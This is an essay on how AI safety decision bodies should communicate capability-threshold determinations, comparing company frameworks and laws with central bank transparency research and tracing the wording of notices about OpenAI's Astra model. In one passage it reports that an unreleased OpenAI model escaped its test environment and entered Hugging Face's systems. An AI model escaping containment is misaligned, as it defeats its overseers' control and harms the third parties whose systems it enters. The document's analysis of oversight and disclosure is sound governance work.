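# How AI safety decision bodies should communicate threshold determinations

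## Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and who needs to know

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities. A framework sets capability thresholds in advance. These are the levels of ability at which the company will need stronger protection, such as the level at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Before a company releases a model, and increasingly while it is still training one, somebody has to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. That formal judgement is a threshold determination. The committee, officers or institute that makes the determination, or formally advises on it, is a decision body, and the public document reporting it is a determination notice.

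People who write these notices have little precedent in their own field. Central bank committees, by contrast, have announced disputed interest rate decisions for decades to audiences that act on single words, and economists have measured what followed. How far that experience applies to AI models depends on who makes the decisions, under what rules, and what outsiders do with the news.

### What a determination is

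OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model equipped with tools reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

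The wording for High is similar but uses weaker adjectives, describing the targets as "reasonably hardened" and the flaws as "operationally relevant". Much of the difference between the two levels therefore depends on words that no test measures directly. Two careful experts could read the same results and disagree about how many systems count as "many", or whether a network counts as hardened if nobody is watching it.

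OpenAI's obligations depend on which threshold a model has crossed. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and its stated rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When the case arose in August 2026, the company paused the work on its Astra model that fell short of new security controls and let other work continue. That is narrower than a halt, unless the new controls count as the Critical standard.

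A test score is evidence for a determination, but the determination can differ from what the score suggests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, describes how the company makes a determination. Staff first run automated evaluations that measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and compare the results with preset levels. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has, so the company also weighs red-teaming by human experts (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), consultation and costlier tests by third parties. It then reaches a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

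A low score may understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may draw out more capability later. This uncertainty is the reason for the precautionary verdict, in which the decision body finds that it cannot rule out a crossing and the company treats the model as if it had crossed. OpenAI's August notice on Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), is an example. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

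A determination also does not settle whether the company will release the model. That depends on residual risk, the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. If OpenAI judges that risk too high, it adds safeguards or does not deploy the model. If it judges the risk acceptable, it records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. So "crossed" does not mean "banned", and a later release does not prove that the determination was wrong.

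OpenAI also uses two scales of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a far lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, yet its top tier for cyber offence repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical definition almost word for word. A notice that does not name the document it applies will leave careful readers unsure what the company has found.

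### Who decides at the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates can approve or reject. The group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company and approves the threat models behind each threshold. It also reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, as OpenAI explained when it issued the current framework in April 2025. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter.

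These layers matter to whoever drafts the notice, because "the Safety Advisory Group recommended", "the chief executive decided" and "the board committee reviewed" describe different actions by different parties. In the August notice on Astra, the evidence "led us to conclude", where "us" could mean the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee.

OpenAI is also changing the rules. It promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. The Astra finding prompted the change, as did a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's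 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a partial answer on 18 November. The fullest press account of its decision rules is a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and it settles disagreements over whether to publish an incident. The Safety and Security Committee, which sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the whole process. These rules do not redefine the thresholds, and the April 2025 text still appears to be the public statement of what they are and who decides whether a model has crossed them. Anyone writing a notice during such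 a transition should cite the version by date, since readers may later judge the decision by a text that did not exist when the body made it.

Accounts differ on who prepares the evidence at OpenAI. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, two officers make the decision. Under the version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the company's models taken together. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow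 from it. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, afterwards receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism.

The Board and the Trust must both approve the report in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This is the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway. Requiring additional approval here is sensible because the argument is convenient for any company in a race and hard for outsiders to check.

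Crossing an Anthropic threshold also triggers less automatically than crossing an OpenAI one. Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, the thresholds have appeared in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, with a separate column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Crossing a threshold still has some consequences, though. For example, a model meets the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include such automation. Once a model has crossed that threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of the Risk Report whenever the public version omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions.

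Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval of the response to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, but did not specify which body made the final decision. The essay *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes the company's approach as the most procedural of the three, with acceptance of residual risk as the step between testing and deployment. An outsider can identify which office decides at Anthropic and, with some effort, at OpenAI. This is harder at Google DeepMind, so naming the deciding council in a notice would be more useful there.

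None of the three companies has anything like a central bank's rate-setting committee, whose members each cast a vote that the bank may publish. The closest is OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations.

### What government institutes do

Governments mostly stay out of the determination. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the developers and report what they find. Neither can declare that a model has crossed a threshold in a company's framework or forbid a release. If an institute reports that a model broke into a simulated company network, the company still has to decide whether that evidence, which is sometimes the best available, meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI lists feedback from governments, academic researchers and industry bodies among the inputs to its risk assessment.

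The European Commission has stronger enforcement powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model and, as a last resort, order the provider to withdraw the model from the market. But it too leaves the first judgement to the provider and reviews the provider's documentation.

### What the law requires

Two state laws and an EU code govern that paperwork. According to a summary by TensorFeed, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary,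 but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| Instrument | What the public gets | What officials get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework; a transparency report on each new model, with a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risk from the company's internal use of models, and reports of critical safety incidents, both to the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report by the time of deployment; internal-use summaries every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
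| New York, RAISE Act | The safety framework and model disclosures close to California's | Reports of safety incidents, to the state | Incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and a Safety and Security Model Report, to the European AI Office | Model report by the time the model goes on the market, with updates afterwards |

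Most of these disclosures are due only when a model is deployed, but determinations now come earlier. When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be Critical, it had not released the model, so no transparency report or EU model report was due yet. California's summaries of internal risk do cover unreleased models, but they go to an emergency office and are exempt from the state's public records law. Crossing a threshold also does not in itself count as a safety incident. As these rules are written, OpenAI could have kept the finding from the public until launch. Anthropic has committed to more than the law requires. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed in public.

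The instruments also leave out much of what makes a decision understandable. None requires a company to publish how its decision-makers voted, whether any dissented, or what the company expects to do next. The EU Code goes furthest by requiring signatories to explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and under what conditions their justification would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. This provides the start of a record of reasons and a forecast, but the public may see only a summary.

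Even a voluntary notice has legal weight. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A drafter who changes the staff's "we could not test for" to "we found no evidence of" therefore risks violating the law.

### Who acts on the news

Six groups have something to decide when a notice appears, and they do not need the same things from it.

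Users, from individuals to firms that build products on a model, must decide whether to keep relying on it. A determination can lead to refusals, monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI already reserves some cyber and biological capabilities for vetted specialists, so a security firm or a laboratory may have to decide whether to apply for access.

Defenders, the people who protect software and networks, have to decide what to fix first and how fast. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders may have an advantage before attackers get similar tools. If that is right, a vague notice wastes some of that time, because defenders need to know which kinds of system are exposed and roughly how soon others may have the same capability. Attackers can read public notices too, which limits how much a company can disclose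 in them.

Governments have to decide whether to test the model themselves, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or change the law. They can often get the details privately, so they mainly need the public text to match what the company told them in confidence.

Rival developers must choose between matching the safeguards and speeding up, and some have written that choice into their own frameworks. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. If a competitor announced that it had crossed a similar threshold, that condition might no longer be met. A carelessly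 worded notice that a model "may have crossed" a threshold can therefore loosen another company's commitments, probably without the writer ever finding out.

For investors deciding whether to buy, hold or sell, the safeguards are an expense and a delay. OpenAI disclosed in August that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called these burdens the most concrete part of the announcement, and investors would likely agree.

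Many staff do not know what the decision body has determined, though it is easy to assume they do. Those who know must decide whether to carry on, object internally or report a breach. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. At OpenAI, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in October 2026 wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni expressed concern that communications about their firing, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This is one side of a contested dismissal, but it suggests that the notice would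 be useful inside the company. An employee who can read what the body decided and why can tell whether a concern is new or one that the body has already weighed.

### The steps of the task

Someone producing a notice can follow these steps in order. The first two come before any drafting because a mistake in either undermines all the later work.

1. Establish who made the determination, on what date, and under which version of which framework.
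2. List the filings that the law attaches to the model, with their recipients and deadlines, and check that the public text will agree with them.
3. State the verdict in the framework's own terms: the model has crossed, has not crossed, or may have crossed.
4. Give the reasons, and mark what the public version leaves out.
5. Record how the decision-makers divided and why any of them disagreed.
6. Explain what the body expects to do next, and what would change its mind.
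7. Choose the moment of release, and decide who, if anyone, hears first.
8. Set out what government institutes and outside reviewers found, including where they differ from the company.
9. Correct the notice when the evidence changes, and return to the decision later to account for how it turned out.

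## What central banks' experience shows about openness

A central bank steers the economy mainly by setting a short-term interest rate, and until a few decades ago most central banks explained very little about how they chose it. The US Federal Reserve did not announce its decisions promptly until 1994, so traders had to infer changes from its dealings in the money market. New Zealand's central bank began to open up in 1989. *How Transparent Are Central Banks?* (Eijffinger and Geraats, 2004) compared nine major central banks and found that New Zealand's and Sweden's were the most open by 2002.

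Central banks had two reasons to become more open. First, governments had given many of them independence from ministers, and the public wanted another way to hold unelected officials to account. Second, the rate they control applies to overnight loans, which almost no household or firm takes out. Their decisions affect the wider economy only by changing what people expect, which moves mortgage rates, share prices and exchange rates.

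The practice then spread far beyond rich countries. *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency Around the World* (Dincer, Eichengreen and Geraats, 2022) tracked 112 central banks from 1998 to 2019. The share that explained changes in policy rose from just over 10% to nearly 60%, and the share that published numerical economic forecasts rose from under 10% to more than 60%. Explaining every decision, including a decision to do nothing, is still less common. In 2019, 53 of the 112 banks did so, up from 40 in 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, 41 banks became more open on balance. Only six became less open, mostly because they published documents late or less often. Anyone setting up a series of notices should expect the same problem, since a missed date attracts less attention than an announced decision to disclose less.

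### Five kinds of transparency

Petra Geraats, an economist at Cambridge, sorts transparency into five kinds by the stages of a decision. As Libich (2006) explains them, political transparency concerns what the central bank wants, economic transparency concerns what it knows, procedural transparency concerns what it does internally, policy transparency concerns how it explains its decisions to outsiders, and operational transparency concerns how it evaluates its own actions. Eijffinger and Geraats say the scheme could apply to decision-making in general, and it fits a threshold determination well.

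| Kind | What an open central bank publishes | What an open AI decision body would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Its objectives in order of priority, a numerical target, and its legal relationship with the government | The capability thresholds, the harm that each one is meant to prevent, and who can overrule the body |
| Economic | The data, models and forecasts it relies on | Test results, the reasoning that links them to real harm, and a forecast of when models will reach the next threshold |
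| Procedural | Its strategy, minutes of its meetings, and votes | The rule for turning evidence into a verdict, an account of the discussion, and how the members divided |
| Policy | The decision on the day, the reasons, and the likely next move | The verdict, the reasons, and what the body expects to do next |
| Operational | Whether it hit its operating target, what disturbed its plans, and how policy contributed to the results | Whether the safeguards worked as planned, what went wrong, and how earlier verdicts turned out |

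AI companies do best on political transparency because they publish their thresholds, whereas in 1998 only about a third of central banks had quantified their main objective. The comparison makes the companies look slightly more transparent than they are, because a 2% inflation target is much easier to check than their thresholds. The companies do worst on procedural transparency, since they do not routinely publish minutes or votes.

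Strength in one kind of openness does not make up for weakness in another. In 2001 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Federal Reserve had the same total score for openness. The ECB was clearer about its objectives, while the Fed was better at announcing and explaining its decisions and indicating what might come next. Eijffinger and Geraats suggest that this may be why financial markets saw the Fed as more transparent. A company that has a long, careful safety framework but doesn't give prompt notice of its threshold determinations is in a similar position to the ECB, and outsiders may well think it secretive.

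Companies should also have someone else score their transparency. Eijffinger and Geraats scored nine central banks on three questions about each kind of transparency, for a maximum of 15 points, and sent each bank its results to check. All nine replied that their total should be higher, and three argued for full marks. The economists changed four of the 135 individual scores.

### Does openness build credibility?

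Credibility is the degree to which outsiders expect a body to do what it says. Openness could raise it through what Geraats (2002), in *Central Bank Transparency*, calls uncertainty effects and incentive effects. Uncertainty effects occur because published information leaves outsiders less to guess. Incentive effects occur because officials behave differently when they know that others will see what they did. For example, a published inflation target makes a miss more embarrassing, which gives officials a stronger reason to avoid one.

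The evidence is best for professional audiences. Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues reviewed it in *Central Bank Communication and Monetary Policy* (2008) and concluded that communication can move financial markets and help forecasters predict interest rate decisions more accurately. They found no consensus on the best way to communicate. Most of the same economists were more guarded in *Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024), where they saw "some promise" in efforts to inform the public, along with many challenges.

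In July 2021 the ECB adopted a symmetric inflation target of 2%, meaning that it would treat inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it. *Credibility Gains from Communicating with the Public* (Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny, 2023) reports a randomised trial of messages about the change. Explaining the target made people more confident that the ECB would keep prices stable. This held even for people who knew little about finance, and the gain lasted even when inflation was higher. Adding relatable topics, such as climate risk and housing costs, made no difference. This suggests that a plain explanation of the threshold and why it matters would help a determination notice more than assurances about readers' other concerns.

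A second experiment tested something closer to a press conference. In *What happens when central banks communicate with non-experts*, Jung and Mongelli studied talks given to visitors to the ECB between 2022 and 2025. About 5,000 people took part, and the talks strongly affected the inflation they expected, according to Central Banking's *Teach people monetary policy to anchor expectations*. Most participants were fairly young and had some financial education, and all had chosen to visit a central bank, so they were probably easier to persuade than the average citizen.

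Both experiments also showed people the message directly, whereas in ordinary life the hard part is getting people to see it. The CESifo working paper *Central Bank Communication with the General Public*, a separate survey of the research, reports that people on average know little about inflation and monetary policy, and that it is difficult to get their attention at all. Most users of an AI model will never open a determination notice and will instead hear about it from a journalist, a colleague or the product itself.

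Openness's effect on economic results is harder to establish than its effect on opinions. In *Central Bank Transparency in Theory and Practice*, Demertzis and Hughes Hallett found that transparency explained about half of the variability in inflation but had no effect on its average level. Eijffinger and Geraats, whose transparency scores the study used, objected that the scores described the banks as they were in 2001, after several had become much more open, while most of the economic data covered 1990 to 2001. When they compared average openness with economic results over the same years, 1998 to 2002, the link with steadier inflation disappeared.

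More surprisingly, their own figures showed higher unemployment in countries whose central banks were clearer about their objectives. They attributed this to other differences between the countries, such as labour market institutions, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from nine cases. That warning applies even more to a comparison of three AI companies.

Larger samples give more encouraging results, but these are also hard to interpret, because well-run central banks have less to hide and may be more likely to choose openness. Governments that reform their central banks also tend to change several things at once, giving them independence, a numerical target and a duty to explain themselves. Unsal and Papageorgiou report that average inflation in emerging markets fell from about 15% in the early 2000s to about 4% in the early 2020s, and that economists largely credit better policy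 frameworks, of which communication is only one part.

*Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency* (Geraats, 2009) found that lower average inflation followed greater transparency, but transparency may not have been the cause. Countries with higher inflation had increased transparency more, and unusually high inflation tends to fall whatever the central bank publishes.

Dincer and Eichengreen, in *Central Bank Transparency*, tried to address this problem with data on 100 countries up to 2006. They used features of each country's politics, such as democracy and stable institutions, to predict how open its central bank would be, and found that the predicted openness went with steadier inflation. The method works only if politics affects inflation solely through openness. That is doubtful, because stable democracies may also manage their budgets better and interfere less with their central banks.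 In *Central Bank Transparency and Independence* (2014), they found that both openness and independence affected the variability of inflation, and that it was still difficult to separate the two.

So there is good evidence that explanations raise trust, and weaker evidence that openness itself improves policy. It is also hard to tell whether publishing candid notices makes an AI company safer, because the companies that publish them may simply be more careful. Candour would then be a useful sign of care, but it would not make a careless rival safer. Requiring that rival to publish would help only if its decision-makers took more care because outsiders would read their reasons.

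### When a public statement does harm

An honest public statement can also leave people worse off. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows how with a model based on Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose.

In the model, each person chooses a number, called an action, and wants it to be close to both the truth and other people's actions. The coordination weight, r, is how much they care about matching other people, and 1 − r is how much they care about the truth. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both signals are right on average but contain errors. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal has smaller errors. The public signal has precision α, and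 each private signal has precision β.

If people cared only about the truth, they would weight the two signals by their precision, and the public signal would get a share of α / (α + β). In the model they give it more:

weight on the public signal = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

In the model, each person rationally relies on the public signal because everyone else will. My private signal is evidence about the truth, but only weak evidence about what you will do, because you have not seen it. The public signal is evidence about the truth and also shows me what you have just read. It matters even more when I think about what you expect me to expect.

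This would be harmless if the public signal were perfect. Woodford, in a comment on the dispute that followed, explains why its errors do so much damage. Private errors tend to cancel out across a large population, but an error in the public signal pushes everybody the same way. Morris and Shin measure welfare by how far people's actions fall from the truth, as the average squared distance with a minus sign in front, so that zero is the best possible result:

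welfare = −(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)²

The table shows the results of these formulas for a coordination weight of 0.75 and a private signal precision of 1. The last column shows what welfare would be if people gave the public signal only the weight its precision justifies.

| Public precision | Weight the public signal deserves | Weight people give it | Welfare | Welfare with the deserved weight |
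|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 33% | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | −0.68 | −0.50 |

When the public signal has a precision of 0.125, people give it three times the weight it deserves and do worse than if nothing had been published. Welfare returns to its level without publication when the precision reaches 0.5, and above that, publishing helps.

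Many readers took *Social Value of Public Information* as an argument for saying less. Svensson (2006) argued in a comment that its model favours openness. Making a public signal more precise lowers welfare only if α/β, the ratio of public to private precision, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is at most one eighth, when r is 0.75, and if r is a half or less, greater precision never lowers welfare. Central banks put far more resources into studying the economy than any private forecaster does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. A central bank's signal is therefore very unlikely to be less than one eighth as precise as a private forecaster's.

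But the one-eighth limit applies only to whether a slightly more precise public signal would do harm. Svensson gives a different limit for deciding whether to publish at all. Publishing is better than silence only if the public precision is above (2r − 1)β, which is half the private precision in this example. Half the precision means a typical error about 1.4 times as large, and a committee could easily be that much worse than a specialist. Svensson replies that complete silence is never a real option, because some public information always exists, and this lowers the precision required.

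In a response also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed to two complications. The more people care about matching each other, the more precise public information must be to justify publishing it. If the weight they place on matching is 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private one. The original model also assumes that everyone's errors are independent, which is wrong if people share a mistaken conventional wisdom.

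They gave an example in which two people's private signals share part of their error. The central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains some of that shared error, or a cruder estimate that does not. If the bank's exposure to the shared error matches the middle case of their formula, and the error is at full size, welfare is −0.39 with the best estimate and −0.35 with the cruder one, even though the cruder estimate's error has twice the variance. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume half as much exposure, which makes the best estimate clearly better, with a welfare of −0.20. The example shows that an estimate with a larger but independent error can be better than one with a smaller, shared error, but it does not show that central banks should publish cruder figures.

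How much of this applies to a determination notice depends on its readers. Investors care a great deal about what other investors will do, and some developers have made their safeguards depend on what competitors do, so both groups probably have a high coordination weight. A defender patching a hospital's servers mostly wants to respond to the real danger. If defenders divide the work, each gains by doing what the others are not. Morris and Shin find that the bias then reverses, and people rely too much on their private information.

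Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so the company's information about it is far more precise than theirs, which usually favours publishing. The company knows less about how attackers would use the model or when a rival will catch up, and a confident statement about a rival's progress could lead a whole industry to act on a guess. Morris and Shin make a similar distinction for central banks, which know their own intentions well but have no special insight into the right level of share prices.

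Shared error is a more serious concern. Companies, government institutes and academics often use the same public benchmarks and similar methods for drawing out what a model can do. If those methods fail to reveal an ability, every group will miss it, and a notice that relies on them will make the mistake harder to correct. Different evidence, such as a trial with human experts, may add more to a notice even if its results are noisier.

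Morris and colleagues also warn that if a central bank shapes market beliefs too strongly, it will find its own opinion repeated in the markets it watches for clues about the economy. A decision body that consults outside experts runs the same risk, and can reduce it with little effort by asking them to write down their judgement before they learn the company's verdict.

### Where the comparison fails

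Central banks decide on a schedule. The Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year, so in five years outsiders can compare about 40 decisions with the reasons it gave. An AI company may make a handful of important determinations in that time, each about a different model and perhaps under a different version of its framework. Without a schedule, silence is also hard to interpret. If a company publishes nothing, its models may be below the threshold, it may not have assessed them, or it may have decided to wait. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are the closest equivalent to a regular meeting.

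Central banks also answer to outside authorities. Adrian, Alwazir and colleagues note in *Central Banks Must Enhance Transparency to Build Trust* (2023) that many central bank laws contain explicit transparency provisions. The UK government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and at the time of Eijffinger and Geraats's study, New Zealand's government could dismiss its central bank governor for missing the inflation target. An AI company, by contrast, writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can rewrite them afterwards.

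Economic theory gives little reason to expect candour from a body that sets its own level of openness. According to Eijffinger and Geraats, Jon Faust and Lars Svensson argue that a central bank with that freedom will probably choose the minimum. They also cite research by Geraats suggesting that publishing economic information can expose a bank to more political pressure if it lacks independence or a clear mandate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness, because the chief executive can reject its recommendations. Publishing the group's evidence without protecting its members could make them more cautious about what they write down.

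A company board is also judging its own product, so it has much more at stake than the central banks that overrated their own openness. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold hurts the company, which gives it a reason to find that the model has not. The bias can also run the other way, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable advertises its capabilities.

An interest rate decision works largely by changing what people expect, so a central bank that explains itself badly weakens its own policy. A company's safeguards, by contrast, restrict a model whether or not anyone reads the announcement. Openness about thresholds therefore matters less for managing expectations than for holding the company to account and giving defenders time to prepare.

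The largest difference from central banking is in how outsiders can check the results. Statistics offices publish inflation figures regularly, and anyone can compare them with the central bank's target. If a company finds that a model may have crossed a threshold, adds safeguards, and no disaster follows, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. A finding that a model has not crossed the threshold is easier to test, since somebody may later show that the model can do what the company said it could not.

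A clean record builds trust slowly. Suppose a company's safeguards are either good, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, or poor, with a 5% chance, and an observer begins by thinking the two equally likely. After one year without a catastrophe, the observer should put the probability that the safeguards are good at 51%. After ten such years, it should be 60%.

A decision body cannot wait that long to become credible. It can publish claims that outsiders can check within months, such as the score it expects its next model to reach on a named test, or the date by which a promised safeguard will be running.

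## Stating the verdict

A central bank announces its interest rate decision as a number, so newspapers seldom disagree about what it decided, though they may disagree about the reasons. A decision body judging an AI model has to put its verdict into words. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that a crossing cannot be ruled out, or it can state a probability. OpenAI's framework has no wording for the uncertain case, so in August 2026 the company had to find its own, and reporters interpreted it differently.

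### Four notices about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had used the same wording with a reporter for Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only at High. It described the new controls on Astra, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, and promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations. It published no test results, so outsiders could not tell whether it was barely possible or almost certain that Astra had crossed the threshold.

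Eleven days later, in its statement on pacing, OpenAI wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Further down, it justified its strictest security rules with the words "we have determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI did not yet know whether Astra had crossed the threshold, but the "may" in such a determination is easily lost when others shorten it. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra "presented a 'Critical' cybersecurity risk", while Constantin, writing for The Next Web, reported that Astra had "neared" a critical threshold. Depending on which report they read, readers could have learned that Astra had crossed the threshold or that it had come close.

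On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that "we now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and this time it gave evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about. In tests supervised by experts, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. In the same notice, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough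 for release.

The release came on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the verdict without qualification, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave careful readers reasons to question it. The browser attack first worked after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that lacked some of the official version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, and the company did not explain how it had weighed Irregular's result against its own.

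| Date | Verdict | Evidence published | Who decided | What would change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | None beyond a mention of tests and expert assessments | Not named | Not stated, though testing continued |
| 18 August | "may meet" | None | Not named | Not stated |
| 1 September | "meets" | Benchmark results and expert-supervised attacks | Not named | Not stated |
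| 3 September | "meets" | Detailed results, including those of outside testers | Not named for capability. For safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group recommended and OpenAI's leadership decided | Not stated for cyber |

None of the four gave a vote or a degree of confidence. The date of the first finding is also uncertain, because the August notice places it on the night of the 6th and the later statement on the 7th. A day makes little difference here, but it would matter when checking whether a company had met a 24-hour reporting deadline.

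### What each form tells a reader

Readers learn from a verdict of "crossed" which obligations now apply to the company, but they may mistake it for a measurement. Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests, and Irregular found new flaws in phones and cloud databases. The verdict looks reasonable because Astra attacked the official release of a widely used browser without expert guidance, but it still depends on how many systems count as "many".

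There are also two ways to meet OpenAI's definition, and the company did not specify which one applied to Astra. Its explanation suggests that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws, rather than plan and carry out a whole attack. Defenders would need to install patches quickly in either case, but they would also need better detection of intruders if a model could run whole attacks.

Readers can easily mistake "not crossed" for "safe". OpenAI allows its advisory group to reach a "not crossed" verdict without deeper investigation when automated tests stay below their preset levels. In September, the company found that Astra did not reach High for AI self-improvement. The model scored 78% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, but this was still below the level the company treats as a sign of High.

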